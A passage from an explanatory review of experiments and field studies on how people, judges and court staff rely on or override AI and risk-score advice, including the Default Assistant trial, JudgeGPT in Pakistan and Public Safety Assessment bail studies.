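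Other participants barely responded to machine advice. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, also asked laypeople to predict reoffending. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, the machine's prediction did not significantly change participants' decisions, even when they received feedback that it was highly accurate. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then found that paying participants for correct answers did not make them more responsive to the advice, but paying them to follow it did, as McLaughlin and Spiess's model of blame would suggest.

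Alon-Barkat and Busuioc point out that none of these reoffending experiments compared the algorithm with a human adviser. The experiments therefore can't show whether people treat a score differently because it comes from an algorithm. They also gave participants only the defendant's profile, with no second source that contradicted the score.

### When a correction takes extra work

The annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe shows how a small change in procedure can affect review. In that experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers told the workers that an AI had extracted each figure, but had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors. All participants had to mark wrong figures as incorrect, and half also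 had to find and type in the right ones.

Participants who had to supply the right figure accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones. In the terms used earlier for benefit claims, the extra work lowered the catch rate and raised the keep rate. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other participants, and the difference disappeared in a statistical model that adjusted for participants' characteristics.

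These effects might not cancel out in an office. Beck and colleagues measured performance on seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion, so participants had more chances to correct an error than to spoil a correct figure. If the extra work had similar effects with a tool that is right 95% of the time, requiring officials to justify each override could raise overall accuracy while letting more of the tool's errors through. The agency's average accuracy would not show that the people harmed by those errors had lost a safeguard.

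A week before the experiment, about 1,200 of the participants answered a survey on their attitudes to AI. Those with less favourable attitudes caught more errors and were more accurate overall. They also rejected more of the correct figures, but this had little effect on their accuracy because most of the figures were wrong. With a more accurate tool, the same scepticism could make them less accurate than people who like AI.

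How often participants caught an error depended on what they needed to know to spot it. They caught 82% of misprinted figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. They could also mistake a correct suggestion for an error. For one table, only 21% accepted a correct suggestion that looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with two ways of reporting emissions from electricity.

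Beck and colleagues offered half of the participants a bonus for finishing in the top tenth for accuracy, but it had no meaningful effect. The bonus was only £0.75, so a larger one might have worked. Showing participants three wrong suggestions first, instead of three correct ones, also did not change how they treated later suggestions.

Beck and colleagues included no group that worked without suggestions, so their experiment shows what made people catch fewer errors but not how much harm the suggestions did.

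### Advice no better than a coin toss

A recent parole experiment did include unaided decisions. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people without relevant expertise to grant or deny parole to candidates whose profiles came from real criminal records. Participants saw a recommendation from a supposed AI for only some candidates. The researchers arranged for the recommendations to be right exactly half the time, counting a denial as right if the person went on to reoffend.

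Participants decided correctly in 60.2% of cases without advice and 59.4% with it, so the advice seems at first to have had no effect. But participants agreed with it 58.9% of the time. Had they ignored it, they would have agreed about half the time. Because the advice was right in half of the cases, these figures are enough to work out the keep rate, k, and the catch rate, c:

(k + c)/2 = 59.4%

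(k + 1 − c)/2 = 58.9%

Solving for the two rates gives a keep rate of about 68% and a catch rate of about 51%. Compared with participants' 60% accuracy without advice, correct advice improved their decisions by about eight percentage points and wrong advice worsened them by about ten. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, but the overall average does not show it because the gains from correct advice offset the losses from wrong advice.

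In a third condition, participants also saw a chart of the AI's supposed bias against one ethnic group. The chart did not significantly reduce agreement with the AI, which was 56.6% in this condition. The same calculation gives a catch rate of about 53%.

Daish and colleagues' main claim is that the chart made decisions fairer. For each participant, they measured the gap between accuracy on Black candidates and accuracy on white candidates. The average gap was 26.6 percentage points without advice, 16.7 with advice and 11.1 with advice and the chart. But participants made eight decisions in the first condition, 16 in the second and 32 in the third, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. A person with no racial bias who is right 60% of the time would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation they ran beforehand found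 no significant effect of the unequal numbers. Still, chance alone could account for most of the apparent improvement.

### Errors that outlast the tool

Advice can also affect decisions that people later make without it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants classified images in a simulated medical task, some with help from an AI that made systematic errors. Those participants kept making the same errors after the AI was removed. If officials responded the same way, withdrawing a faulty tool would not immediately restore their earlier judgment, and former users would be a poor benchmark for unaided decisions.

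Vicente and Matute's participants were new to the task and may have repeated the AI's errors because they took them for the correct rule, not because they had lost a skill. An experienced adjudicator already has a rule of her own, but she might lose some of her ability to read a long file if software does it for her. A single session with novices cannot show whether this happens or how long it lasts. Finding out would require testing officials without the tool before an agency introduces it and again months or years later, alongside colleagues who never used it.

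### Lay participants and experts

Nearly all of these experiments used laypeople, whose behaviour may be a poor guide to that of officials. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) cautions that online recruits are not representative of experts, and that they only make predictions, whereas experts make decisions. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, suggest that much of the automation bias in published studies may come from participants who had no reason to review the AI's advice properly.

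They base this on a comparison of studies that did and did not find the bias. Of the studies that found it, five used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend, and two used experts on tasks unlike their own work. Three studies of experts doing realistic versions of their own work found much weaker evidence of bias, and four others found none. The survey's totals do not quite match its breakdown, and it counts studies without combining their results statistically, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

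Lack of a stake in the decision does not explain the pattern well. The Dutch citizens had nothing to gain from a careful decision, yet nearly nine in ten went against the score. Payment for accuracy did not change how much people followed advice in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment, and the bonus had no effect on Beck and colleagues' annotators. Professional pilots, whose training covers engine fires, still shut down a working engine in the simulator. Having a stake can even increase deference if the official risks being blamed for a failed override.

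Knowledge may matter more. Beck and colleagues' participants caught most errors that anyone could see but missed most of those that took knowledge of the rules to spot. An experienced adjudicator knows the rules of her own field, so she should catch more of these, but only if she looks at the relevant evidence.

The studies differed in their tasks as well as their participants. Ziadeh and Knoche note that most of the studies that found automation bias asked for predictions about the future, which are harder than judgments about the present and tend to make people rely more on AI. Easier tasks could therefore partly explain the weaker bias among experts. Also, five of the seven studies of experts doing their own kind of work were about medicine. A doctor who doubts a recommendation can often examine the patient again or order another test, while a benefits adjudicator may have only the file.

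## Experiments with search and drafting aids

A search aid influences what an official reads, whereas a score or recommendation gives her something to accept or reject. The search aid's worst failures therefore involve material she never sees, and an experimenter can detect them only by knowing beforehand what a good search would find.

### The search for a decisive patent

One earlier patent can be enough to defeat a patent application. In *Machine Learning and Human Capital Complementarities*, Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal (2020) asked 221 MBA students to find the patent that had defeated a particular application. Some students used a prototype machine-learning search tool, and others used keyword search. Some in each group also had an expert's advice.

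Machine learning favoured earlier patents that were worded like the application, even when they were not the most relevant ones. Applicants write the text that the tool tries to match, and patent law lets them define their own terms, so they can describe a familiar thing in unfamiliar words. An application for a vacuum flask might call it "a vessel with an evacuated thermal barrier". A tool that looks for similar wording will rank patents on vessels and thermal barriers, such as industrial storage tanks, far above an old patent for a "double-walled bottle that keeps drinks hot", which describes the same invention but shares hardly any words with the application. Choudhury and colleagues call this problem input incompleteness, and note that it may result from strategic behaviour by applicants.

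Someone using keyword search has to think of her own terms, and may try "bottle" or "flask" even if neither word appears in the application. An expert in the field can also supply such terms. Choudhury and colleagues conclude that when an application's wording is incomplete, finding the most relevant prior art takes expertise in the field.

A searcher who misses the old patent makes an error of omission, like the adjudicator who stops after thirty useful pages.

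The students were not patent examiners, and all worked on the same application. A professional examiner would know more of the field's vocabulary but might not have time to use it. The experiment also compared the two kinds of search, whereas an examiner could use both. Patent offices have since adopted newer search tools, some of which may handle synonyms better.

### What a court missed without AI

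Courts have to search long files too, often without an opponent to point out what is missing. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff because the defendant did not respond to the lawsuit. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. The court's staff receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in such cases each year. Worledge and colleagues estimate that the court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on each request and must check more than a dozen legal requirements in that time. The files in the study averaged 55 pages, which leaves about four seconds a page.

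The team audited 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment to a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid debts and collects them for itself. Three trained law students checked each case independently, and the team took the majority view on each requirement. The audit found that:

- 4% of the cases had a major defect that should have prevented judgment, such as a lawsuit filed too late or no proof that the plaintiff owned the debt.
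- 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount of the judgment.
- 32% had errors that the plaintiff should have corrected before judgment.

If the 4% figure holds across 30,000 requests, about 1,200 people a year lose cases that the court should have rejected.

Some of the 188 cases came from a random sample of judgments already granted, so that sample could not have included rejections. The 92 cases the team sampled from all requests are more revealing. The court rejected none of them, although the audit found major defects in six. The court's staff had no AI tool when they let those defects through. Debt buyers prepare the paperwork, and staff with four minutes per case can approve a company's request without checking it as easily as they can a computer's recommendation.

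Six cases are too few to estimate an error rate precisely, and some of the labels are open to dispute. Before the majority vote, pairs of students agreed about the date of the last payment in 88% of cases and about ownership of the debt in 97%. The findings still show why past decisions are a poor standard for judging an assistant's accuracy. If the team had treated the court's rulings as correct, it would have counted an assistant's warnings about the six cases as mistakes.

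### How the assistant finds and checks quotations

Worledge and colleagues designed their software, which they call the Default Assistant, with the court's judges and attorneys. It deals with each requirement in several steps:

1. Text recognition converts the scanned file into text, which the software stores page by page.
2. A search retrieves the four or ten pages that seem most relevant to the requirement.
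3. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, picks out the quotations and tables it needs from those pages.
4. An ordinary program looks for each quotation or table in the original text. It replaces the model's version with an exact copy and discards anything it cannot find.
5. The model receives only the passages that passed this check. It writes a recommendation of "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation that cites them.

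The reviewer can click a citation to see the passage highlighted on the original page. The fourth step should prevent invented quotations, a common fault of language models. It does not check whether a passage supports the conclusion or whether another page contradicts it. In the disability claim described earlier, the nurse's hopeful note would pass this step.

For most requirements, the plaintiff must supply evidence, and the assistant flags the requirement if it finds too little. If the search misses the page with the evidence, the likely result is a false alarm, which a reviewer can resolve by checking the file. A missed page is more dangerous when it contains contrary evidence, such as a second, earlier date of last payment, because the assistant would then recommend "satisfied" and cite a genuine quotation in support.

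### The trial with law students

To test the assistant, the team recruited 66 law students and gave them 80 minutes of training designed with one of the court's research attorneys. The team randomly assigned students to work with or without the assistant. Each student had 12 cases to review, with ten minutes per case and a checklist of requirements. The published comparison uses 204 reviews in each group, or 408 in total, which is about half of the 792 that 66 students with 12 cases each would produce. The paper does not explain the difference.

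The assistant raised average accuracy on a requirement by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time spent on it by 25.9%. Both differences were statistically significant. The table shows accuracy for each requirement, with the assistant's own accuracy for comparison.

| Requirement | Students alone | Students with assistant | Assistant alone | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of last payment date, within four years of the lawsuit | 78% | 88% | 87% | 34% |
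| Proof of the balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 30% |
| Proof of the debtor's last known address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 31% |
| Proof of each change in the debt's ownership | 88% | 93% | 92% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 7% |
| Valid sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | 30% |
| Request for no more money than the complaint sought | 90% | 91% | 93% | 24% |

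The gains in accuracy were statistically significant only for the first three requirements, which all involve searching many pages for a particular fact. Checking a quoted date is much quicker than finding it. The assistant saved less time on changes of ownership, which take more reasoning, and on the debtor's agreement, where the reviewer already knows where to look.

Accuracy counts both defects that students missed and sound paperwork that they rejected. Worledge and colleagues also report the share of defects that students caught, which they call recall. Converted into numbers of reviews, the results are:

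| Requirement | Defects | Caught by students alone | Caught with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date | 32 | 29 | 31 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| Amount requested | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Balance written off | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Changes of ownership | 6 | 3 | 3 |

In total, students caught 67 of 89 defects without the assistant and 75 with it. Most of the improvement was in the amount requested, where they caught six more. (The paper describes this change as a matter of one or two cases, but its own percentages imply six.)

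With the assistant, students' recall on the debtor's address (the share of defects they caught) fell from 68% to 63%, but their accuracy rose by seven points because they missed only one more defect and rejected far fewer sound cases. A difference of one missed defect is too small to show that the assistant made students less vigilant.

Across the whole trial, the published percentages imply that students made about 165 mistakes without the assistant and 90 with it. Wrongful rejections of sound paperwork fell from about 143 to 76, and missed defects fell from about 22 to 14. So roughly nine-tenths of the improvement came from fewer wrongful rejections.

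### How students handled wrong recommendations

Worledge and colleagues counted a case as over-reliance when students followed a wrong recommendation on a requirement that unaided students had judged correctly. This is close to the strict definition used earlier, although the aided and unaided students were different people. Students corrected most of the assistant's errors. There was some over-reliance across the requirements, but it affected few cases, and the benefit of correct recommendations outweighed it.

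Students also sometimes rejected correct recommendations. Averaged over the seven requirements, the assistant alone was about 92.7% accurate and students using it were about 93.7% accurate. Over 1,428 decisions, that is about 104 errors for the assistant and 90 for the students. If students corrected more than half of the assistant's errors, they accepted fewer than 52 of them. Students must then have made at least 38 errors by overruling the assistant when it was right, so they kept at most about 97% of its correct recommendations.

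Review was still worthwhile, but its one-point gain over the assistant was not statistically significant. If the assistant were 98% accurate and students kept its correct answers at the same rate, review would lower accuracy even if they caught every error.

Every student with the assistant in the trial saw recommendations, explanations and citations together, so the published results cannot show how much the citations alone contributed. Other research on whether explanations and citations reduce over-reliance has had mixed results.

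### What might change in a real court

In the trial, the assistant's main benefit was fewer wrongful rejections, which would be of little use to a court that rejected none of 92 requests. The court needs its staff to catch more defects, particularly major ones. Students caught major defects in eight of 11 reviews without the assistant and in nine with it.

The larger difference is between the court and the unaided students. Neither had AI, but the students caught eight of 11 major defects and the court caught none of six. The students had more time, an explicit checklist and recent training that included examples of unacceptable cases. They also knew they were in a study. A court could adopt a checklist and allow more time without buying any software. It would have to accept some false findings, though, because the unaided students wrongly found a major defect in 18% of the reviews that had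 none.

Court staff have less time than the students in the trial, so the assistant might help them more. Judging by the reported time savings, students spent about 5.8 minutes on a case without the assistant and about 4.3 with it. A staff member with only four minutes may never reach the page that matters unless software points to it. But she may also have no time to open the citations, and would then approve the assistant's conclusions unchecked. The trial cannot show which effect would be stronger.

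The way the experiment scored unfinished work may have made the assistant look better at catching defects. When a student ran out of time, the website marked all unfinished requirements as satisfied, so any defects among them counted as missed. This probably happened more often in the unaided group, which was slower.

Court staff also have months of experience with these cases, whereas the students were new to them. Experience might help staff spot a bad recommendation, but Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that long-term use could lead to over-reliance or under-reliance. They are planning a year-long study with the court.

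### Summaries and highlighting

An aid can also shorten a document or mark the parts worth reading. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in an experiment with 206 students from nine American law schools. Each student read three legal complaints, answered factual questions about them and judged whether the plaintiff should win. Students were randomly shown a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting, both or neither.

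The summaries and highlighting came from the same model, which the information company Thomson Reuters already used to help its editors write summaries. As the model writes a summary, it gives each word of the complaint a weight. The software shaded the words with the largest weights most darkly. Nobody had trained the model to produce useful highlighting.

Students with neither aid took an average of 22 minutes, and those with highlighting alone took just under 16, a reduction of about 30%. Summaries alone made no difference to speed. Students with both aids were faster than those with neither but slower than those with highlighting alone. Average accuracy on the factual questions was between 85% and 88% in all four groups. The aids did not measurably change students' opinions of the plaintiff's case or how many scrolled to the end.

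A one-sentence summary could not have answered many of the questions, which asked for details such as the state where a company had its address. With highlighting, students worked in the original text and could still read the sentences around each marked passage. The highlighting does not seem to have drawn their attention away from unmarked parts. A companion paper, *Effects of XAI on Legal Process* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2023), found that it had no effect on the proportion of time students spent on each section of a document.

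The experiment provides little evidence about over-reliance because the students saw only good output. The researchers started with 100 complaints and considered only the 58 whose summaries two attorneys had both rated fit to publish. They might have learned more about automation bias from the other 42. The data also date from early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and current models can write much longer and more detailed summaries.

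Highlighting could also make people check a draft less carefully. Nielsen and colleagues describe an earlier study by Norkute and colleagues (2021), in which two legally trained employees reviewed AI summaries for accuracy and style. Highlighting cut their time per complaint from 148 to 83 seconds and increased their trust in the summaries. The study did not measure the quality of their reviews, so they may have saved time by finding the evidence sooner or by checking less of it.

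### Writing and revising with AI

Most experiments with AI drafting have tested lawyers in training. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave 59 law students realistic drafting assignments, with and without GPT-4. According to a summary by Worledge and colleagues, AI saved a lot of time and had little or no effect on the quality of the work.

A more recent trial, described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, tested the stages of legal work separately. Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues (2026) gave about 100 law students a sequence of tasks. First, the students drew together legal source materials, and those who used AI produced work that was 50% to 70% better, in less time. Next, all the students applied the law to a client's problem without AI, and those who had used it earlier still did better. Finally, everyone used AI to revise a memo. Weak drafts often improved, but some of the stronger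 ones got worse.

In Vicente and Matute's experiment, people kept repeating an AI's systematic errors after they stopped using it. The Minnesota students, by contrast, seem to have got a sound account of the law from their AI tool. People may carry what they learn from a tool into later work without it, whether what they learned is right or wrong.

The third result looks like over-reliance, since some students replaced their own good work with something worse, but chance could produce the same pattern. Grades for legal writing are imprecise, so some drafts receive a high grade partly through luck. On average, those drafts would score lower the next time even if their quality had not changed, and unlucky drafts would score higher. A comparison group that revised without AI would have helped separate this effect from the effect of AI, but every student used AI in the final stage.

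### Judges with an AI assistant in Pakistan

The largest experiment with AI drafting took place in working courts. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. The first group, of 1,197 judges, received a chatbot called JudgeGPT and training in using it for judicial work. The second, of 180 judges, received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law. The remaining 182 judges took the general course without access to the chatbot.

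JudgeGPT used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family and a library of about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. It retrieved the ten passages that best matched each query and gave them to the model, which cited them in footnotes. Judges could use it for research, summaries, translation and drafting. The first group's training stressed the risk of invented citations and the need to check answers against their sources.

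Judges who had the specific training logged in about 56 times on average and submitted 212 requests, while those who had only the general course logged in about ten times and submitted 25. The specific training also led judges to make more requests to improve or summarise text and to ask fewer open-ended legal questions, which are harder to check.

Mehmood and colleagues also classified the requests by how much of their role the judges handed over. In nearly 60%, judges asked for information. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have already reached a conclusion and wanted help with the writing. In another fifth, judges asked JudgeGPT to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning, or write an opinion or order with little input from the judge.

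A judge who decides a case before asking AI for a draft has an independent answer to check the draft against, unlike one who asks AI for both the decision and the draft. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports that in areas of law he knows well, Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has decided the case. He also co-authored a survey of 112 federal judges, more than 60% of whom reported having used at least one of several popular AI tools in their judicial work.

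Courts with more JudgeGPT users resolved more cases. Because court statistics cover whole districts, the researchers compared districts with different shares of judges who had received the chatbot and its training in early 2024. In a typical district, where about 20% of judges had received them, the estimated effect was 1,848 extra cases resolved a year, or 6.3%.

That is a surprisingly large effect. If the other 80% of judges worked as before, each JudgeGPT user would have had to resolve about 31% more cases. Judges in the trial reported deciding an average of 115 cases a month, or about 1,000 in nine months. In roughly the same period, a judge with the specific training sent JudgeGPT a little over 200 requests, or about one for every five cases. Such light use seems unlikely to have sped up work so much. The judges may have shared what they learned with colleagues, or something else may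 have changed in the districts with more users. The researchers did find similar results when they left out one region at a time.

The evidence on quality is less direct. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%, so resolving more cases does not seem to have led to more challenges. But these were appeals to other judges within the trial courts, and the data end about nine months after the training. A losing party may also fail to notice an error in a well-written judgment, or be unable to afford an appeal.

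Mehmood and colleagues also had a language model compare opinions that the same judge had written before and after the training. The model picked the later opinion as better in about 59% of comparisons for judges who had JudgeGPT and the specific training, and in 42% for judges without access. A language model might rate prose more highly if a similar model had helped to write it. To check the model's choices, the researchers asked two Pakistani lawyers to compare opinions without knowing which came first. The lawyers agreed with the model about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73%).

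Someone would have to read the case file, as the Los Angeles auditors did, to determine whether an opinion describes the evidence correctly, because neither the model's preferences nor the lawyers' can show this. The trial also had no planted errors, so it cannot show what share of errors judges caught in the drafts they accepted. Reversals by higher courts would test the judgments more strictly, but Mehmood and colleagues expect that it may take several years before there are enough to study.

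## Field studies of judges who are given risk scores

Researchers can check bail decisions within about a year, using court records that show which released defendants missed a hearing or faced new charges. Appeals may take years to show whether judges with an AI assistant wrote sound judgments. American courts have used risk scores long enough for economists and statisticians to study working judges instead of volunteers. *Judging Risk*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that the debate over whether these tools are valid or biased has neglected how judges use them. The field studies mostly find that judges often override the tools, although the tools still influence some of their decisions.

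### What the Public Safety Assessment shows a judge

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points system used at a defendant's first hearing after arrest. It counts nine factors, mostly from the defendant's criminal record, such as earlier convictions and missed court dates. Age is the only demographic factor. The PSA gives a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the weights appear to come from an ordinary statistical regression, rounded to make scoring easier, so the PSA is much simpler than most of what people now call AI.

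A second formula combines the scores with local considerations, such as how much risk the county will tolerate, to produce a recommended decision. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the main choice is between cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to leave jail, and a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise to return to court. The judge gets a printout with the scores, the recommendation, and the defendant's age and criminal history used to produce them.

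The judge also has a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Sometimes the defence attorney tells the judge how long the defendant has lived in the area and whether he has a job or family there, and the prosecutor may say more about the arrest. The PSA uses none of this information.

### The Dane County trial

Dane County held the first randomised field trial of the PSA, which Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived. Staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. Nobody else knew the pending numbers, so prosecutors could not time a charge to get a printout or avoid one. Random assignment lasted 30 months, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The published analyses use interim data on 1,891 people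 from the first 12 months, with one hearing each.

The number of decision-makers is less clear. Imai and colleagues refer throughout to "the judge", as if one person had decided every case. According to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*, court commissioners make these decisions and do not have to follow the PSA. The trial may therefore reflect the habits of only a few people, even if it includes many cases.

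Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations, including those that the judge never saw. Their counts give these rates of agreement:

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended cash bail and judge imposed it | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| PSA recommended a signature bond and judge gave one | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
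| All cases in which they agreed | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) |

The judge overrode about a quarter of the recommendations she saw, and nearly half of those for cash bail. She agreed with 75.5% of the PSA's recommendations when she had the printout and 70% when she did not. The difference of 5.6 percentage points is the PSA's influence, and it is statistically significant. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report 70% as the rate for judges with the PSA, but it is the rate without it. Most of the agreement would have occurred without the PSA, because a long criminal record worries a judge anyway.

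The true influence could be somewhat larger, because the same court handled both groups. A judge who kept seeing printouts could have learned what raises a score and applied that knowledge to cases without printouts. Imai and colleagues report evidence that a printout in one case did not affect decisions in others, but such a test could miss gradual learning.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

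To find out whether the printout improved decisions, researchers need to know which decisions were right. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a signature bond as right if the defendant then appears in court and stays out of trouble, and cash bail as right if the defendant would have missed court or gotten into trouble on a signature bond. Court records show whether a signature bond was right, but nobody can observe what defendants who received cash bail would have done without it.

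Field studies of judges face the selective labels problem, in which a judge's decision determines whether the case later produces an outcome that researchers can use to grade that decision. A judge who detained everybody would have no recorded failures. When a tool wrongly recommends detention and the judge agrees, researchers have no record that either was wrong, so they can't simply calculate how often judges in real courts catch a risk score's errors.

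Random assignment avoids this problem when researchers compare decisions made with and without the score. In Imai and colleagues' data on new crimes, for example, the judge happened to give 705 signature bonds in each group. Of the defendants given those bonds, 211 committed a new crime in the group without the score, compared with 202 in the group with it. These mistaken bonds made up 22.4% of all cases without the score and 21.3% of all cases with it.

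Nobody can count the needless cash bail directly. But chance alone decided who went into which group, so both groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If more of those people received signature bonds, fewer of them received cash bail. Correct signature bonds rose from 52.4% to 53.1% of cases, so needless cash bail must have fallen by about 0.7 points. In symbols, if M is the share of mistaken signature bonds and S is the share of sound ones,

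change in errors = (M with PSA − M without) − (S with PSA − S without)

Errors therefore fell by a little under two percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a slightly updated version of the data and adjusted for defendants' characteristics. They found no significant change in errors for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes, either overall or among men, women, white defendants or non-white defendants.

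The trial could hardly have found a large effect, because the printout changed few decisions. If it changed 5.6% of them, all for the better, the error rate would fall by 5.6 percentage points. That is less than the margin of error in a simple comparison based on the published counts, which is about seven points in either direction, though Ben-Michael and colleagues' adjustments may narrow it. The null result is good evidence that the PSA did not transform this court's decisions, but it does not rule out a modest benefit or modest over-reliance.

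### The PSA without the judge

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked how well the PSA would have done alone. Selective labels are a bigger obstacle here, because no group of defendants had bail set by the PSA alone. When the judge imposed cash bail and the PSA would have led to a signature bond, the outcome under a signature bond is unknown, so the researchers could calculate only a range for the difference between the PSA and the judge.

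Even so, the range showed that following the PSA would have led to more needless cash bail. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. The PSA's overall error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's for new violent crime, which only about one defendant in twenty committed. For preventing missed court dates, the judge was clearly better if one considers needless cash bail at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken signature bond. At lower ratios, the data did not show which was better, and the PSA was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tested. Llama 3, an open-source language model, was also harsher than the judge when the researchers gave it the same facts.

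These comparisons reflect both how well a rule ranks defendants by risk and how often it imposes bail. Most defendants stay out of trouble, so a rule that imposes bail more often will usually make more errors of this kind, even if it ranks defendants better. A county could make the PSA more lenient by raising the score at which it recommends bail, without changing the scores themselves. To compare skill at ranking alone, researchers have to hold the release rate constant.

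### Which judges gain by overriding

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city's own risk tool recommended detention for defendants with the highest score for new crime, about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release, or 18% overall.

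The study had no randomised printouts, but shift schedules determined which judge heard a case, so defendants who arrived at similar times were assigned to judges more or less at random. Angelova and colleagues used this to estimate what detained defendants would have done:

1. They plotted each judge's release rate against the share of her released defendants who missed court or faced arrest for a new crime.
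2. They extended the line through these points to a release rate of 100%, where no outcome would be hidden. This gave an estimate of 14.7% for all defendants.
3. They repeated the calculation for defendants below each risk score. For those whom the tool would release, the estimate was 13.8%.
4. They compared each judge's results with those the tool would have produced while releasing the same share of defendants.

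Without the second and third steps, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on what one assumes about detained defendants.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and that nearly 70% did no better than random choice. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points without releasing any more people. By this measure, most of the judges relied too little on the tool.

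The other 10% did better than the tool. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, so their override rates would not identify them, and they did so for defendants who looked similar on the factors the tool uses. They seem to have made better use of information that the tool ignores. In a survey, they gave more weight than the weaker judges to mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, and less to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were more likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses, and detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on release had been accused of a serious violent crime.

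A court could not let only the better judges override the tool, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably. The estimates also depend on how the line is extended to a release rate of 100%, although Angelova and colleagues got similar results with several other methods.

The tool's advantage was also small. Refusing to release the defendants it rated high-risk would lower the misconduct rate among released defendants only from 14.7% to 13.8%. The judges did badly in the comparison mainly because the people they released were, on average, slightly riskier than defendants as a whole.

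Judges can reject half of a tool's warnings and still be influenced by the rest. The judges in this study often overrode the tool, yet release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where its recommendation switched from release to detention. Some of that drop may be a reasonable response to a higher score.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk tool for felony sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) compared sentences before and after the tool was adopted, though other changes in sentencing policy could distort this comparison. They also compared offenders who scored just above and just below a cut-off. This works because these offenders pose nearly the same risk but get different recommendations, though it is less informative about people far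 from the cut-off.

Stevenson and Doleac reported in an earlier version of the paper that judges responded to the tool by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and no detectable fall in incarceration.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account of the study, age, employment and marital status predicted more lenient sentences than the tool recommended, while Black defendants received harsher ones. The leniency is not necessarily a mistake, because a sentencing judge may think that a 19-year-old deserves less punishment even if he is more likely to reoffend. A bail judge in Angelova and colleagues' city, by contrast, is allowed to consider only the risk of misconduct. If a study evaluates judges only on reoffending, it will count decisions that serve their other aims as errors,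 which economists call the omitted payoff problem. The harsher sentences for Black defendants are more difficult to defend, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that they may reflect bias.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. They assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. That assumption fails if judges imprisoned people because of warning signs that the score did not reflect.

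The scores also appeared to lose influence over time. Research on complacency would suggest the opposite, but Skitka's students and the pilots in the simulators worked with aids whose successes they could see. A judge who gives a low-risk offender a short sentence may hear of him again only if he commits another crime, so she is more likely to learn of the tool's failures than its successes. This could explain the decline, though judges may also have paid more attention to the tool when it was new.

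### What a recommendation adds to a score

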